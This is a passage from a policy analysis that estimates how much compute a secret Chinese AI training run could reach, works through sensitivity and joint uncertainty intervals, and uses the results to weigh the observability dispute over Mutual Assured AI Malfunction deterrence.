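The simplest way to find the important assumptions is to change each one while leaving the others alone. The table does this for the April calculation, which gave 5.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP:

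| Change | Multiplier | Result (FLOP, or effective compute for methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of 50% instead of 35% | 1.4 | 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Smuggled chips at the top of Epoch AI's interval | 1.6 | 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 200 days instead of 100 | 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit | 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Concentration share of 50% instead of 10% | 5 | 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
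| One year of secret progress in methods | 3 to 60 | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

Smuggling has a small effect because smuggled chips are only part of the stock. Replacing ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled chips with Epoch AI's upper figure of 1.6 million more than triples that estimate, but raises the national stock only from 1.8 million to about 3 million.

The upper part of the range for methods applies only to catching up with the known frontier. For a lead beyond it, the multiplier would be at most 3 to 10.

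The effect of changing an assumption can also depend on the assumption's starting value. ChinaTalk's separate, demand-based estimate of the stock divides 558,000 H100e by the share of chips in use. ChinaTalk says that changing this share by one percentage point moves the result by about 186,000 H100e, but that is the average over its range of 10% to 30%. Raising the share from 10% to 11% lowers the estimate by about 507,000 H100e, while raising it from 29% to 30% lowers it by only 64,000.

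The changes in the table are also not equally likely. Epoch AI's upper figure for smuggling has about a one in twenty chance of being too low, but nobody has measured how likely Beijing is to pool half the country's chips in secret. Ranking the inputs fairly requires moving each one to a similarly unlikely value.

### Why the worst cases should not all be multiplied

A cautious official might take the worst figure for smuggling, the concentration share and methods, then multiply them. The result would be about 490 times the April calculation:

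5.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 1.63 × 5 × 60 ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>29</sup>

The combined bound stacks several worst-case assumptions. It exceeds the roughly 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP that Epoch AI thought an openly funded American project on the scale of Apollo could reach by the end of 2027. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the Chinese figure includes better methods, but a secret programme using half of China's chips is very unlikely to have greater effective compute than the American project.

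The chance of several bad surprises is much smaller than the chance of one. If three independent inputs each have a 5% chance of being at or above their worst-case values, the chance that all three are is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

That number greatly overstates how safe the stacked ceiling is, because the product could also exceed it if one input were far worse than its worst-case value and another only moderately bad. To find the real chance of exceeding the ceiling, the analyst has to combine the whole range of each input.

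### Finding a joint interval

Suppose an analyst assigns these ranges for late 2026:

| Input | Central value | 90% interval | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips inside China | 3 million H100e | 1.9 to 4.8 million | 1.6 |
| Concentration share | 10% | 2% to 50% | 5 |
| Operations performed per chip | 35% utilisation for 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic | Half to double | 2 |
| Efficiency of methods, compared with the best American ones | 1 | One third to 3 | 3 |

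The last row allows for Chinese methods being a year behind or a year ahead, assuming the lowest published rate of progress. The ranges for the share and the methods are judgements based on little data. They assume that Beijing has decided to attempt a secret run.

A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one Epoch AI used to estimate smuggling, would multiply random draws from the four ranges. The joint 90% interval is the range of results left after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

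There is a shortcut if the inputs are independent and each is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The analyst takes the logarithms of the four factors, squares them, adds them up and takes the square root:

√(ln²1.6 + ln²5 + ln²2 + ln²3) ≈ 2.12

The joint factor is e<sup>2.12</sup>, or about 8.3. The central result is 9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the 90% interval for effective compute runs from 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 7.6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Multiplying the four upper values gives a factor of 48, for a stacked ceiling of 4.4 × 10<sup>28</sup>. Effective compute has a 5% chance of exceeding the joint upper figure but only about a 1 in 750 chance of exceeding the stacked one. Multiplying four 5% chances would have given 1 in 160,000, which is far too low.

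The joint interval is still very wide, with a top about 70 times its bottom. On these assumptions, a secret run has about a 9% chance of exceeding the effective compute of an end-of-2026 frontier run. With a central assumption that Chinese methods are a full year ahead, the chance would rise to about 32%.

### Which uncertainty matters most

The same squared logarithms show how much each input contributes to the width of the interval:

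| Input | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Concentration share | 58% |
| Efficiency of methods | 27% |
| Operations performed per chip | 11% |
| Chips inside China | 5% |

A perfect chip count would reduce the joint factor only from 8.3 to 7.9. If inspectors established the concentration share exactly, the factor would fall to 4. The size of this difference depends on the ranges the analyst chose, but the ranking is fairly robust. Even if the chip count were uncertain by a factor of 2.5 either way, it would add less uncertainty than the methods do.

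A good chip count still matters, because it determines the central estimate. If China had 30 million H100e instead of 3 million, the whole interval would move up tenfold. Existing counts rule that out, so making them more precise adds little.

One poorly known input often dominates such a model. In ChinaTalk's model of the new American rental rule, about half the spread in the results comes from uncertainty about how much Chinese renting the rule will stop.

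### When the inputs move together

The shortcut treats the inputs as independent, which makes the joint interval too narrow if they tend to rise together. A government determined enough to pool half its chips would probably also run them for longer and assign its best researchers to the work.

Epoch AI faced a smaller version of this problem when it estimated smuggling. It divided 2025 into three periods because a ban on Nvidia's H20 changed the market partway through the year. It then applied the same random adjustment to all three periods. If it had sampled each period independently, high values in one would have offset low values in another, and the total for 2025 would have looked more certain than the total for 2024.

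The equivalent here is to assume that the inputs are somewhat correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair of inputs, the joint factor rises from 8.3 to about 23. The upper figure becomes 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>, and the chance of exceeding an end-of-2026 frontier run doubles to 18%. If the inputs were perfectly correlated, the joint interval would be as wide as the stacked one.

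A government planning for the worst case should therefore use roughly 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> as its high estimate, though the true figure could be higher.

### Adding rented chips

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those chips would add 1.2 million H100e to the 3 million in China, an increase of only 40%, but they are more concentrated. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Capacity at the tracked sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. The three Johor sites must therefore average at least 220,000 H100e each, nearly three times Horinger's capacity. A site of that size could perform 6.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, more than Grok 4's training run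 used.

In April, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs. By November, it counted them as about a third of the computing power China can use for frontier models. It cites Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips, which the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled.

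Rented chips therefore belong in an estimate of what Chinese companies can do, though they are poorly suited to a secret state programme. Their supply is also uncertain. ServerNews reported in October that IFP expected Chinese renting to reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. Washington's November licensing rule could prevent that growth, and Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent earlier that month. The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, which could leave much of ByteDance's capacity unaffected if officials read the exemption broadly.

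### Can deterrence rely on observation?

How well rivals can see each other's AI programmes matters most if they intend to act on what they see. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, strikes on data centres.

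The threat of sabotage works only if rivals notice the project in time, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would. They argue that satellites could easily observe a large American project in the desert, and that burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. They say an intelligence agency needs only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most AI companies. States could also use the threat to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spying alone.

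Jason Ross Arnold disputes this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. Progress could also be too fast for spies to report, or spread over too many laboratories to follow. A state that discovers a spy may not be able to tell whether he came to monitor its progress or to steal its methods.

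Observers could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI program. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design. He points to DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior American officials even though DeepSeek had worked in the open.

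Others share his doubts. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says that one of the main limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons is the difficulty of seeing when a rival crosses a threshold.

### What the calculation says about the dispute

The chip count supports the view of Hendrycks and colleagues. China can't build a stock of chips ten times larger than outsiders think without leaving traces in factories, trade records and satellite images. If a bid for dominance needed a new multi-gigawatt site, outsiders would see it being built. At the current rate of growth, a project that started small would soon have to expand to keep up with the frontier.

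The two largest uncertainties, the concentration share and the efficiency of methods, favour Arnold. Together they account for about 85% of the width of the joint interval, and satellites measure neither. China could raise the share from 2% to 10% by changing what existing data centres do.

The choice of estimate would also determine how often a deterrence policy went wrong. The stacked ceiling of 4.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> is about nine times an end-of-2026 frontier run, so a government that acted on it would conclude that China had already crossed the policy's threshold. A government that acted on the central estimate, about a fifth of a frontier run, would see no danger and could miss a real project. Estimates of physical inputs are much too loose to justify sabotage, though they can justify further investigation.

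Beijing would have even less evidence to work with. A tenth of the computing power operating in the United States at the end of 2025 could have performed about 3.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days, seven times the computation used to train Grok 4. American companies routinely run clusters of that size, so a Chinese analyst would find it hard to recognise an unusual concentration of chips.

Defenders of MAIM have narrowed what rivals need to detect. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* focuses on "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people. This makes the red line clearer but harder to monitor, because chips doing such research look the same as chips doing other work. The article also argues that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage shortly after starting such research. If so, rivals would have very little time to detect it, which strengthens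 Arnold's objection about speed.

The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose are a better answer. Inspectors with access to job records could greatly reduce the uncertainty about the concentration share, which is the largest uncertainty in the calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could one day check code on site and report only whether a facility was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. They call this speculative, and it would require the consent of the state under suspicion.
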